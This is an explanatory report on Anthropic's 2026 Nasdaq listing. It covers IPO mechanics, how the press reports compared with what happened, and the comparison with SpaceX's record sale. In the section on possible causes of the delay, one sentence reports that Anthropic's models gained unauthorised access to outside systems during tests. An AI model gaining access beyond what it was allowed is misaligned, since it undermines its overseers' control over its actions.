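# Anthropic's stock market listing: the plans, the SpaceX record and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

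## What happens when a company goes public, and what was Anthropic before it did?

In August and September 2026 the press reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, was preparing a share sale that could match or beat the largest ever. Elon Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX had set that record in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and the sale set a new record. The buyers now own part of the company, but its founders and a group of independent trustees have most of the control over the board.

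An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before an IPO, a company raises money privately from investors it approaches itself, who cannot easily sell their shares. Afterwards, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares, and the company must publish audited accounts. This was a large change for Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an early September analysis that excluded all press reporting, has no figures for the company's margins, net income or cash because Anthropic had never published any.

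### From the confidential draft to the first trade

An American IPO starts with the S-1, a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks, and the terms of the sale. A company may first submit the S-1 as a confidential draft. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) opened this route to all companies; previously, only smaller, newer ones could use it. A company that drops its plans at this stage keeps its accounts private. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) described the step as an option to go public, dependent on market conditions.

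SEC staff then read the draft and send comments, and the company revises it. The staff check the company's disclosure and do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the securities. According to KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* (2025), the SEC releases the correspondence no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026.

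The company then files publicly. It must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the meetings where it and its banks present the shares to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so its road show could begin on 10 November at the earliest. At the time of filing, Anthropic (2026) had not set a price range or a number of shares, and the cover of the S-1 had blanks for both figures.

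The banks that run the sale are called underwriters, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's. The underwriters and the company set a price range, then ask investors how much they would buy. Investors reply with an indication of interest, which states how many shares they would like or how much money they would put in (Empower, *How to buy an IPO*). The underwriters collect the replies in an order book, a list of who wants how many shares and at what price. Too few orders can force the price down or delay the sale. If the book is full at the top of the range, the underwriters can raise the price further, and it can change until the road show ends, according to the broker RBC Direct Investing. Anthropic's book was evidently full, since the shares were priced at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 (Compton 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*).

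No one may sell a share until the SEC declares the registration effective. The SEC did so for Anthropic on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the offer price of $83 the same day. The underwriters then divide the shares among the investors who asked for them. RBC Direct Investing's *IPOs Explained* warns that when orders exceed supply, some investors get part of their request and some get nothing. Large institutions usually receive most of an IPO. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% for retail (individual) investors, which would be as many as 196 million of the 980 million shares in the basic offering.

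Trading began the next day, and from then on buyers and sellers on the exchange set the price. The first trade was at $111.50 and the day's high was $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the close on 19 November, the shares had fallen to just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that price, an investor who had received shares at $83 was up about 17%, while one who bought at the opening trade was down about 13%.

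Most insiders could not yet sell freely. In a lock-up, founders, staff and early investors agree not to sell their shares for a set time after the IPO, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. The SEC does not require lock-ups. They are private agreements that usually run for 90 to 180 days, according to the online lender and broker SoFi, and a company can let different groups sell on different dates. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

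### Proceeds, valuation and share price

News reports about an IPO tend to mix up three numbers, which are easier to tell apart with a made-up example. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares after its IPO, including 50 million new shares it has just sold to the public at $20 each.

If 50 million of a company's 1 billion shares are sold at $20 each, the proceeds, or money raised, are $1 billion. The valuation, or price of the whole company, is $20 billion. Calling this a "$20 billion IPO" therefore overstates the money raised by a factor of 20.

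Underwriters usually also get an over-allotment option, which lets them buy up to 15% more shares at the offer price. In the example, that is 7.5 million shares and another $150 million. The underwriters typically sell 57.5 million shares at the start, which leaves them 7.5 million short. If the price rises, they use the option to buy those shares from the company at the offer price, less their fee. If the price falls below $20, they buy the shares on the exchange instead. This supports the price, and the company issues no extra shares. The final proceeds can therefore remain uncertain for some weeks after trading begins.

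| Invented company | Share price | Shares sold | Proceeds | All shares | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | $20 | 50 million | $1.00 billion | 1,000 million | $20.00 billion |
| With the full over-allotment option | $20 | 57.5 million | $1.15 billion | 1,007.5 million | $20.15 billion |
| The same, after the shares rise to $25 | $25 | 57.5 million | $1.15 billion | 1,007.5 million | $25.19 billion |

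The option adds 15% to the proceeds and less than 1% to the valuation. When the share price rises by a quarter on the exchange, so does the valuation, but the company receives nothing. The share price alone doesn't show how large a company is, because a company can split every share in two and halve the price without changing its value. SpaceX's offer price of $135 and Anthropic's of $83 therefore don't show which company was larger.

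Two more details matter for Anthropic. Existing shareholders sometimes sell shares alongside the company, and they keep the money from the shares they sell. Many companies have also promised shares that do not exist yet, mostly to staff. A fully diluted valuation counts those shares too. If the invented company had granted options on another 100 million shares, its fully diluted valuation would be $22 billion at the offer price.

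Anthropic's basic offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, the figure in most first-day reports. The underwriters also had a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, exactly 15% of the basic offering, and had used it in full by 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced on closing the sale that this brought the proceeds to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who had sold shares. Anthropic also raised $26.0 billion in a concurrent private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. All of these sums are correct, but a comparison with another company's IPO is valid only if it uses the same measure for both.

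AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The valuation briefly passed $2 trillion during the first morning of trading, according to CBS News, but this did not change Anthropic's proceeds. A day later, investors were paying $97 for shares Anthropic had sold at $83. That difference could be seen as a cost to the company, although the $97 price came from trading in a small part of the stock, and it is far from clear that Anthropic could have sold more than a billion shares at that price.

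### Anthropic before the listing

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its seven co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The company sells access to Claude, a family of AI models that write, analyse and program, and to Claude Code, an agent for software developers. Individuals can subscribe, and businesses that build Claude into their own products pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's top models, had a list price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written.

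Anthropic's main customers are businesses, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credited an early focus on them for the company's lead over its rivals in June. A November 2025 survey of US companies by Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

While it was private, Anthropic reported its growth in run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run-rate of $12 billion. Anthropic's stated run-rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end, and passed $47 billion in May 2026. Its actual revenue for 2025, which the prospectus later disclosed, was $4.6 billion, roughly half the year-end run-rate. Both figures are correct, but for a company growing this fast, the run-rate is a better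 guide to current revenue than last year's total, as long as the customers stay.

That condition matters because Anthropic has promised to spend so much. Training and running its models takes compute, meaning time on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and the company reserves it years ahead. It has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business alone. Estimates of its total commitments rose through the autumn. AllMind counted a little over $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements. In late September, Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported $518 billion. A month later the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. These counts may not cover the same contracts, so the increase doesn't show how much Anthropic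 signed in between.

Anthropic had plenty of cash when it went public. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. The prospectus shows a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but much of that was a one-off charge. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to notes held by investors, which Anthropic had to revalue, without spending any cash, as its own stock became more valuable.

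The case for raising more money depends on the years ahead. The IPO and the private placement brought the company about $118 billion before fees. Together with the $131 billion, that covers less than a third of $800 billion, and the rest has to come from customers or further fundraising. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned of a mismatch between customers who can leave at any time and cloud commitments that will squeeze the company's margins if demand slows. Some of the contracts are easier to end than the totals suggest. For instance, Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029 but can be ended earlier on 90 days' notice.

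Several of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. Amazon had invested $18 billion by AllMind's count, with up to $15 billion more to follow as it delivers computing capacity. Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia pledged up to $15 billion between them in November 2025. Google is also a shareholder, and all four companies sell Anthropic computing capacity or the chips that provide it. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought non-voting shares in the private placement, alongside the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC. Some of what these companies invest comes back to them as sales, so the price they are willing to pay is weaker evidence of Anthropic's worth than the price a purely financial investor would pay. Anthropic also had purely financial investors. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led its last private round, in May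 2026, which raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), an unusual legal form for a company of its size. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of its board.

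## What was reported about the plans, and how did the reports compare with what happened?

Until Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, most of what the public knew about the planned share sale came from unnamed people talking to reporters. They were right that the sale would match or beat SpaceX's and that the founders would get extra voting power. The valuation they gave was a third too high, and most of the dates they gave in the summer were one to two months too early.

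### From the first reports to the confidential draft

Reports that Anthropic was preparing for an IPO were circulating by December 2025. Asianet Newsable relayed a report that the company had hired a law firm to start work on the IPO, which could come as early as 2026. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had not decided when or whether to go public. Both could be true, because a company needs lawyers long before it commits to a sale.

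On 26 March 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic's executives were considering a listing as early as the fourth quarter. Some bankers expected the sale to raise more than $60 billion, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*. The Information's report turned out to be more accurate than most later ones.

Anthropic confirmed its plans on 1 June by announcing its confidential draft filing, but gave no date, price or number of shares. Bloomberg reported the same day that the shares could begin trading as soon as the autumn (*Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, was more cautious, calling a confidential S-1 "still a maybe" and noting that many such filings come to nothing. In early June Bloomberg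 named Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase as the underwriters, and bankers were estimating an October launch, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

### The August reports

The claim that Anthropic expected its IPO to be at least as large as SpaceX's comes from a Bloomberg story of 20 August, which ran in full as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, who asked for anonymity because the information was not public, also said Anthropic might file publicly as soon as the end of August. They gave no valuation and said Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had avoided discussing one in recent investor briefings. They warned that the details, including the IPO's size, could change.

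One person told Bloomberg that Anthropic was considering supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, for Dario Amodei and the other co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported this first, and its two sources described the shares as a way to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

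The New York Times went further on 21 August, citing two unnamed people who said Anthropic's bankers had been talking to potential investors about raising more than $100 billion, which could value the company at $2 trillion. The news agency AFP summarised the story in *Anthropic market debut could break SpaceX IPO record*, published by Gulf News. Anthropic declined AFP's request for comment.

Other outlets then repeated the two stories, which made the claims look better supported than they were. AFP's article relied on Bloomberg and the Times for its account of the plans. *Anthropic hopes to surpass SpaceX's record IPO raise when it finally floats* (Wheatley, 2026) relied on Bloomberg, but changed "expects" to "privately hoping". Neither article had its own source on the size of the sale.

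### How the date moved from August to November

Anthropic had not filed publicly by the end of August. On 4 September Reuters reported a new schedule, in a story that Gulf Times ran as *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026). Its sources had expected the prospectus as early as the week of 7 September, but now expected it in late September. The road show would start in mid-October at the earliest, and the listing would be complete a few days before the US midterm elections on 3 November.

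Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was aiming for November, later than the October date many investors had in mind. The Journal's sources, again unnamed, said the timing could still change. 凤凰网's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026) summarizes the report in Chinese. Investors still expected a valuation of about $2 trillion and proceeds of up to $100 billion.

By 22 October the expected valuation had fallen to $1.5 trillion. Reuters reported that day, in KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, that the prospectus could appear in late October, followed by a road show in the week of 9 November and a listing in mid-November. The schedule held. Anthropic filed on 26 October and confirmed that its shares would trade on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public*.

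Another report suggested that the listing might be delayed again. On 6 November four people familiar with investors' discussions told Reuters that some potential buyers doubted Anthropic could start its road show the following week and list in November (*AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Technology shares had just had their sharpest sell-off in a year, and some investors thought a valuation of $1.5 trillion was at the high end. Twelve days later Anthropic priced its shares above the range, at that valuation, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

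| Claim | Reported by | Sourcing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing as early as the fourth quarter, raising over $60 billion | The Information, 26 March | Unnamed sources; bankers' estimates | Right on both |
| Launch as early as October | Bloomberg, early June | Bankers' estimates | A month too early |
| IPO to match or beat SpaceX's | Bloomberg, 20 August | People familiar with the matter | Right |
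| Public filing as soon as the end of August | Bloomberg, 20 August | People familiar with the matter | Eight weeks too early |
| Extra votes for the founders | The Information, by 20 August | Two people familiar with the matter | Right: the Founder LLC's Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote |
| IPO of more than $100 billion | New York Times, 21 August | Two unnamed people | Too high: $93.5 billion with the over-allotment option |
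| Valuation of $2 trillion | New York Times, 21 August | Two unnamed people | Too high: $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| Prospectus in late September, listing before 3 November | Reuters, 4 September | People familiar with the matter | Wrong: 26 October and 19 November |
| Listing in November | Wall Street Journal, 18 September | People familiar with the matter | Right |
| Road show and November listing in doubt | Reuters, 6 November | Four people familiar with investors' discussions | The listing went ahead on 19 November |

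The reports were least accurate about dates, but a report can describe a plan correctly even if the plan later changes. Anthropic may have intended in mid-August to file by the end of the month. Bloomberg and Reuters both warned that the plans could change, a warning that headlines tend to leave out.

Bloomberg's claim about size came closer to being wrong than the table suggests. At $70 to $78 a share, the original 825 million shares would have raised between $58 billion and $64 billion. Even with the full over-allotment option, the offering would have raised at most about $74 billion, just under the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its basic offering. Anthropic's IPO set the record because demand was strong enough for the company to sell 19% more shares at a higher price.

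The $100 billion figure is harder to judge because it was too high for the IPO alone, but Anthropic raised $119.5 billion including the concurrent private placement, and the bankers may have been thinking of the total. The $2 trillion valuation was too high as a forecast of the offer price, although the shares briefly traded above that level on the first morning. Bankers preparing to sell the shares had an interest in high expectations, as did investors who already owned some. This is a reason to trust their figures less than the company's filings, even if everyone was sincere.

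### Why did the listing slip?

If Anthropic had filed at the end of August, the 15-day rule would have allowed a road show from mid-September and a listing soon after. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff on 19 August that Anthropic could go public as early as September, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic filed about two months after the date in Bloomberg's report.

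The delay has no documented cause. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported the first change of schedule, and the only explicit reason comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, who said some of Anthropic's advisers wanted time to show investors the accounts for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, as proof of the company's competitive position. According to 新浪网's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Journal's report, the advisers wanted to present the figures after OpenAI's September launch of its Astra model.

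The prospectus covers the first nine months of the year, which is consistent with this explanation but only weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic needed third-quarter accounts to list on 19 November, whatever its reason for choosing that date. SEC rules treat accounts as out of date for an IPO once they are about four and a half months old, so half-year figures would have expired around 11 November.

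By early November, some investors were asking for October's revenue, which Anthropic had left blank in an updated S-1. They wanted to know whether growth had picked up after slowing in recent months, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Ordinary preparation probably explains the first few weeks of the delay. In early September Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, which would let it borrow and repay money as needed. Analysts were due to meet the company once the facility was arranged, and companies usually wait a few weeks after those meetings before publishing the prospectus. Reuters also reported that IPO schedules often change.

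Other possible causes have less support:

- **The SEC's review.** No report blames the SEC's review of Anthropic's drafts for the delay. Reuters did report that SEC comments had held up another company, the data-centre operator Nscale. Once the SEC releases its correspondence with Anthropic, it should be clear how long the review took.
- **Market conditions.** Rising interest rates and falling AI shares led several companies to postpone their IPOs in the autumn, including Nscale, Switch and SB Energy. Anthropic had already chosen November by 18 September, before the worst of the sell-off, and KSL described it as the one large technology company still pressing ahead.
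- **Concerns about AI safety.** A former Anthropic researcher's public warnings had started a debate in September about whether AI was developing too fast. The Journal's sources said Anthropic had settled on November before that. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in the summer, but none of the reports on the schedule links this to the delay.
- **The dispute with the US government.** The government ended its contracts with Anthropic in March and labelled the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. AFP described this as something that could put investors off, and did not connect it to the date.

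The best available explanation is therefore that routine preparation took up the first few weeks of the delay and waiting for the third-quarter accounts took up the rest. Under the schedule reported on 4 September, Anthropic would have listed before the midterms, and so before the two-day fall in AI shares that followed them.

### The race with OpenAI

The main reason reporters gave for haste was OpenAI, which submitted its own confidential draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. Both companies needed very large sums from many of the same investors. Garfinkle described speculation that Anthropic could reduce demand for shares in its less profitable rival by listing first. In September, some of Anthropic's investors also told the Journal that demand for its shares could weaken if OpenAI raised a large amount privately before the listing. OpenAI was then in early talks about a funding round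 that would value it at more than $1.2 trillion.

Anthropic's computing commitments were another reason to raise money, but the company already had plenty of cash, so they were not a reason to raise more in September rather than November.

OpenAI had largely dropped out of the race by the time Anthropic postponed its listing. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March. *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Friar told employees at the August staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner. She also said that OpenAI was "running its own race".

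This probably made it easier for Anthropic to wait. A company that expects its main rival to list next month has a strong reason to hurry, but by late August Anthropic could expect to list first even if it waited until the end of the year. None of the reports says that Anthropic's advisers reasoned this way.

OpenAI last stated its position publicly on 4 November, when its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Being ready to list is a weaker commitment than Friar's statement in August that OpenAI would be public that year.

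### Why Anthropic did not answer the reports

Anthropic answered the Financial Times in December 2025. After it submitted its draft in June, it declined to comment to AFP in August and to Reuters in September, October and November, when Reuters asked about investors' doubts. American securities law explains much of this change.

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer its shares to the public before it files a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so it can include an interview or press release that stirs up interest in the shares. The rule is meant to make investors rely on the prospectus, where the company is legally liable for errors, rather than on publicity. A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose, so the ban applied to Anthropic until 26 October. If a company breaks the ban, the SEC may delay the offering, and buyers may be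 able to demand their money back.

Anthropic made its 1 June announcement under Rule 135, a narrow exception that lets a company give a few basic facts about a planned sale, such as the type and amount of shares and the expected timing. The company may not name its underwriters and must include a notice that the announcement is not an offer. Anthropic's statement was a few sentences long, included that notice and did not mention a bank.

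Rule 135 did not allow Anthropic to dispute a $2 trillion valuation, because that would have meant discussing what the shares were worth. But the rule would have let Anthropic announce an expected size or date for the offering, so its silence on those points was partly a choice. A company might make that choice because plans that change every few weeks are awkward to announce, and because once it has corrected one wrong report, reporters may take its silence about the next as confirmation.

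Filing publicly relaxed the restrictions without removing them, since Anthropic's written sales material still had to be based on the prospectus.

The rules are looser for conversations with large institutions. A company may "test the waters" by meeting them privately before it files to gauge their interest. Rao's summer briefings fit this description, and Anthropic planned more meetings with potential investors in late September. On 17 September executives also showed new products to early investors and partners at the company's headquarters, and a dinner followed at a San Francisco steakhouse.

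Many people outside Anthropic therefore knew something about its plans while the company said nothing publicly. The Times report described what bankers had told potential investors, so at least some of the leaked information had passed through those conversations. Large investors could question Anthropic's finance chief in person, while individual investors had to rely on second-hand accounts of the answers until late October.

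## Did Anthropic's share sale surpass SpaceX's?

Yes, Anthropic's share sale was about 8.5% larger than SpaceX's. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its basic offering, and SpaceX raised $75.0 billion. The underwriters of both companies then used their over-allotment options in full, which brought the totals to $93.5 billion for Anthropic and about $86 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX still had the higher valuation at its offer price.

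For two days, though, the answer depended on which figures one compared. On 19 November CBS News compared Anthropic's $81.3 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion, which is a fair comparison of the basic offerings, but $81.3 billion was about $5 billion less than SpaceX's full total. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, noted that morning that Anthropic would pass the larger figure if its underwriters used their option. Anthropic announced the next day that they had.

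Anthropic's option added 15% to its basic offering of $81.3 billion, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. SpaceX's option was also for 15%, so Anthropic's percentage lead is the same with or without the options.

### SpaceX's sale in June

SpaceX priced its IPO at $135 a share on 11 June 2026, began trading the next day and closed the sale on 15 June. It sold 555,555,555 Class A shares, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That is $75 billion divided by $135, so the company presumably decided how much to raise and then calculated the number of shares.

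KSL's *Factbox-Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* explained that SpaceX also set its price before the road show, instead of using the meetings to test demand. SpaceX's investors could only accept or decline the $135 price, while Anthropic's investors bid the price up.

At $135 a share, SpaceX was valued at about $1.77 trillion, according to a Reuters figure cited by GovConWire. The shares closed their first day at $160.95, up 19%, and had fallen to $147.49 by 23 October.

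SpaceX's total with the option is somewhat uncertain. Its underwriters bought another 83,333,333 shares from the company, bringing the sale to 638,888,888 shares, or $86.25 billion at the offer price. AllMind took the same figure from SpaceX's final prospectus. But SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion and does not explain the difference of roughly $550 million.

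The lower figure may leave out the underwriters' fee, since the gap is about 0.6% of the total and Anthropic's underwriters charged about 0.7%. This is a guess, because "gross" ought to mean before fees. Anthropic's sale is larger either way, by $7.3 billion on the higher figure and $7.8 billion on the lower one.

### Saudi Aramco's earlier record

SpaceX took the record from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which listed in Riyadh in December 2019. Aramco initially sold 3 billion shares at 32 riyals each, raising $25.6 billion. The following month, the underwriters exercised their option on another 450 million shares, which brought the total to $29.4 billion. SpaceX and Anthropic each raised roughly three times as much.

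Inflation narrows the gap only a little. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since Aramco's sale, so its proceeds are worth about $33 billion in late-2026 dollars, or $38 billion with the option. Prices would have had to more than triple for Aramco's proceeds to match Anthropic's. Inflation affects the comparison with SpaceX even less, because its sale and Anthropic's were only five months apart.

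Aramco's sale was also different because the Saudi government sold shares it already owned, about 1.5% of the company, and the money went to the government, not to Aramco. The sale held the IPO record for more than six years.

### How Anthropic enlarged its offering

Anthropic originally planned, on 10 November, to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would not have surpassed SpaceX's sale. Those terms were still on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing. On 18 November the company raised both the number of shares and the price.

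The extra shares contributed more to Anthropic's record than the higher price did. At $83 a share, the original 825 million shares would have raised $68.5 billion, less than SpaceX's $75 billion. The 155 million shares that Anthropic added raised another $12.9 billion. Without them, Anthropic would have needed a price of about $91 to break the record.

Anthropic seems to have added almost as many shares as it could that night. SEC Rule 462(b) allows a company to register more shares at pricing without a new review if they are worth no more than 20% of the maximum value originally registered. Including the option, Anthropic had planned to sell up to 948.75 million shares, worth $74.0 billion at $78. If that was the registered maximum, the limit was $14.8 billion. The enlarged sale and option added 178.25 million shares, worth just under $14.8 billion at $83. A much larger increase would probably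 have meant going back to the SEC and risking a delay.

All of the added shares were new. The only existing holders who sold were the seven co-founders, who sold 3,378,378 shares each. Their combined 23,648,646 shares were the number planned before the increase and about 2.4% of the basic offering. At $83 a share, each co-founder received about $280 million before fees, for a total of $1.96 billion. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) had put their sales at $1.75 billion, the value of the same shares at $74, the middle of the price range.

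Anthropic used 22 banks for its share sale. Ten were book-running managers, which take orders from investors. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the sale, and the other eight were J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Barclays, Wells Fargo, BofA, Deutsche Bank, RBC and UBS. SpaceX also used 22 banks, with the same ten as book-running managers. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports the fee from Anthropic's final prospectus as $0.56122 a share, or about $630 million on the whole sale. That is a very low rate compared with the 7% that underwriters commonly charge on a mid-sized American IPO.

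### How strong was the demand?

By the end of the road show's first day, 10 November, investors had ordered about twice as many shares as Anthropic was offering. Orders reached six times the supply by 12 November and nearly seven times by 15 November, according to *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026), which drew on Reuters and Bloomberg reports. At the last count before pricing, orders totalled nearly $500 billion, about $400 billion of it from institutions and the rest from individuals. That was almost eight times the value of the original offering and about six times that of the enlarged one.

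These multiples greatly overstate how much stock investors wanted. Kedrosky (2026) called oversubscription largely a marketing statistic in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*. The banks choose the size of the sale, help set the price, collect the orders, decide who gets shares and then leak the result. Institutions ask for more than they want because they expect to receive a fraction of it, and Kedrosky once bid for all of Facebook's IPO. Institutions can do this safely because the orders aren't binding.

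Kedrosky's most extreme example is Unitree, a Chinese robot maker that listed in August 2026 after individuals had ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. Within a week the shares had fallen 46% from their opening high, but they still traded at nearly four times the offer price. The example is therefore better evidence against buying on the first day than against the demand being real.

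Anthropic's pricing is better evidence of demand than its order count. Ehsan argued that banks usually enlarge a sale and price it above the range only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. Investors did not have to pay when they placed their orders, but they then had to pay for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

Even so, pricing above the range was not entirely unexpected. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), a Bloomberg story, noted that some companies start with conservative terms so that demand can push the price up. Anthropic's range implied a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, below what some investors had expected. On the day Anthropic published the range, the Financial Times reported that the company's bankers were already preparing for a valuation of $1.5 trillion or more.

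One of Bloomberg's sources said demand was much stronger than it had been for SpaceX at the same stage. This comparison is more useful than the raw multiple because investors inflated their orders for both companies, but it comes from one unnamed person. The same source said the only comparable deal was the 2020 IPO of the data company Snowflake, whose shares rose 112% on their first day. Anthropic's rose 17%, slightly less than SpaceX's.

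The banks' use of the over-allotment option is little evidence of demand beyond the first days, because the shares only had to be trading above $83. It also left later buyers without a possible source of support for the price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out that banks that have covered their extra sales this way no longer need to buy shares on the exchange.

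### Who got the shares

The Straits Times reported that bankers told prospective investors Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers, and that some others would get less than they expected. The IPO was therefore less open to new owners than its size suggests.

Individual investors could receive up to 20% of the basic offering, or $16.3 billion of stock. They ordered close to $100 billion, so on average they could have received at most about a sixth of what they asked for. Individuals in Europe, Australia and Japan could also take part.

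The banks turned away orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. Some of Bloomberg's sources said US arms-export rules were part of the reason. Some of the rejected investors looked for other ways to invest, including through a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

A resale market formed before trading began. The brokerage JonesTrading offered a block of up to $500 million of stock at 3% to 5% above the eventual IPO price. Dina reported that Anthropic does not recognise transfers it has not approved, so buyers risked paying for shares they could not register in their own name.

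### The private placement

The seven companies in the private placement bought 313,253,007 non-voting Class N shares for $26.0 billion. They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, and Anthropic paid no underwriting fee on the sale. Cape Fear Advisors compiled most of the following details from the final prospectus.

| Buyer | Amount | Connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Supplies cloud computing and chips; owned 13.4% of Anthropic afterwards |
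| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Designs AI chips that Anthropic uses |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Supplies chips under an agreement from July 2026 |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leases Anthropic equipment for about $125 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Anthropic owes it at least $47 billion for computing up to June 2033 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | One of three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need |
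| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Arm of TSMC, which manufactures the chips |

Some reports counted this money towards the record. On 12 November Bloomberg added the $26 billion to an IPO of up to $64.4 billion and concluded that the combined sale would be the biggest listing ever. At the time the claim depended on the placement, because the IPO alone was smaller than SpaceX's. There is a case for counting the placement, because Anthropic did receive the cash, at the same time and at the same price per share as in the IPO.

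But an IPO record measures how much stock a company can sell to the public, and the public could not buy these shares. Anthropic did not register them with the SEC, and the IPO could have gone ahead without them. The buyers had also committed to spend fixed sums at the IPO price, whatever it was, so a higher price gave them fewer shares but did not reduce the total they paid. If such sales counted, a company could set a record by persuading its suppliers to buy more stock on the day of its IPO.

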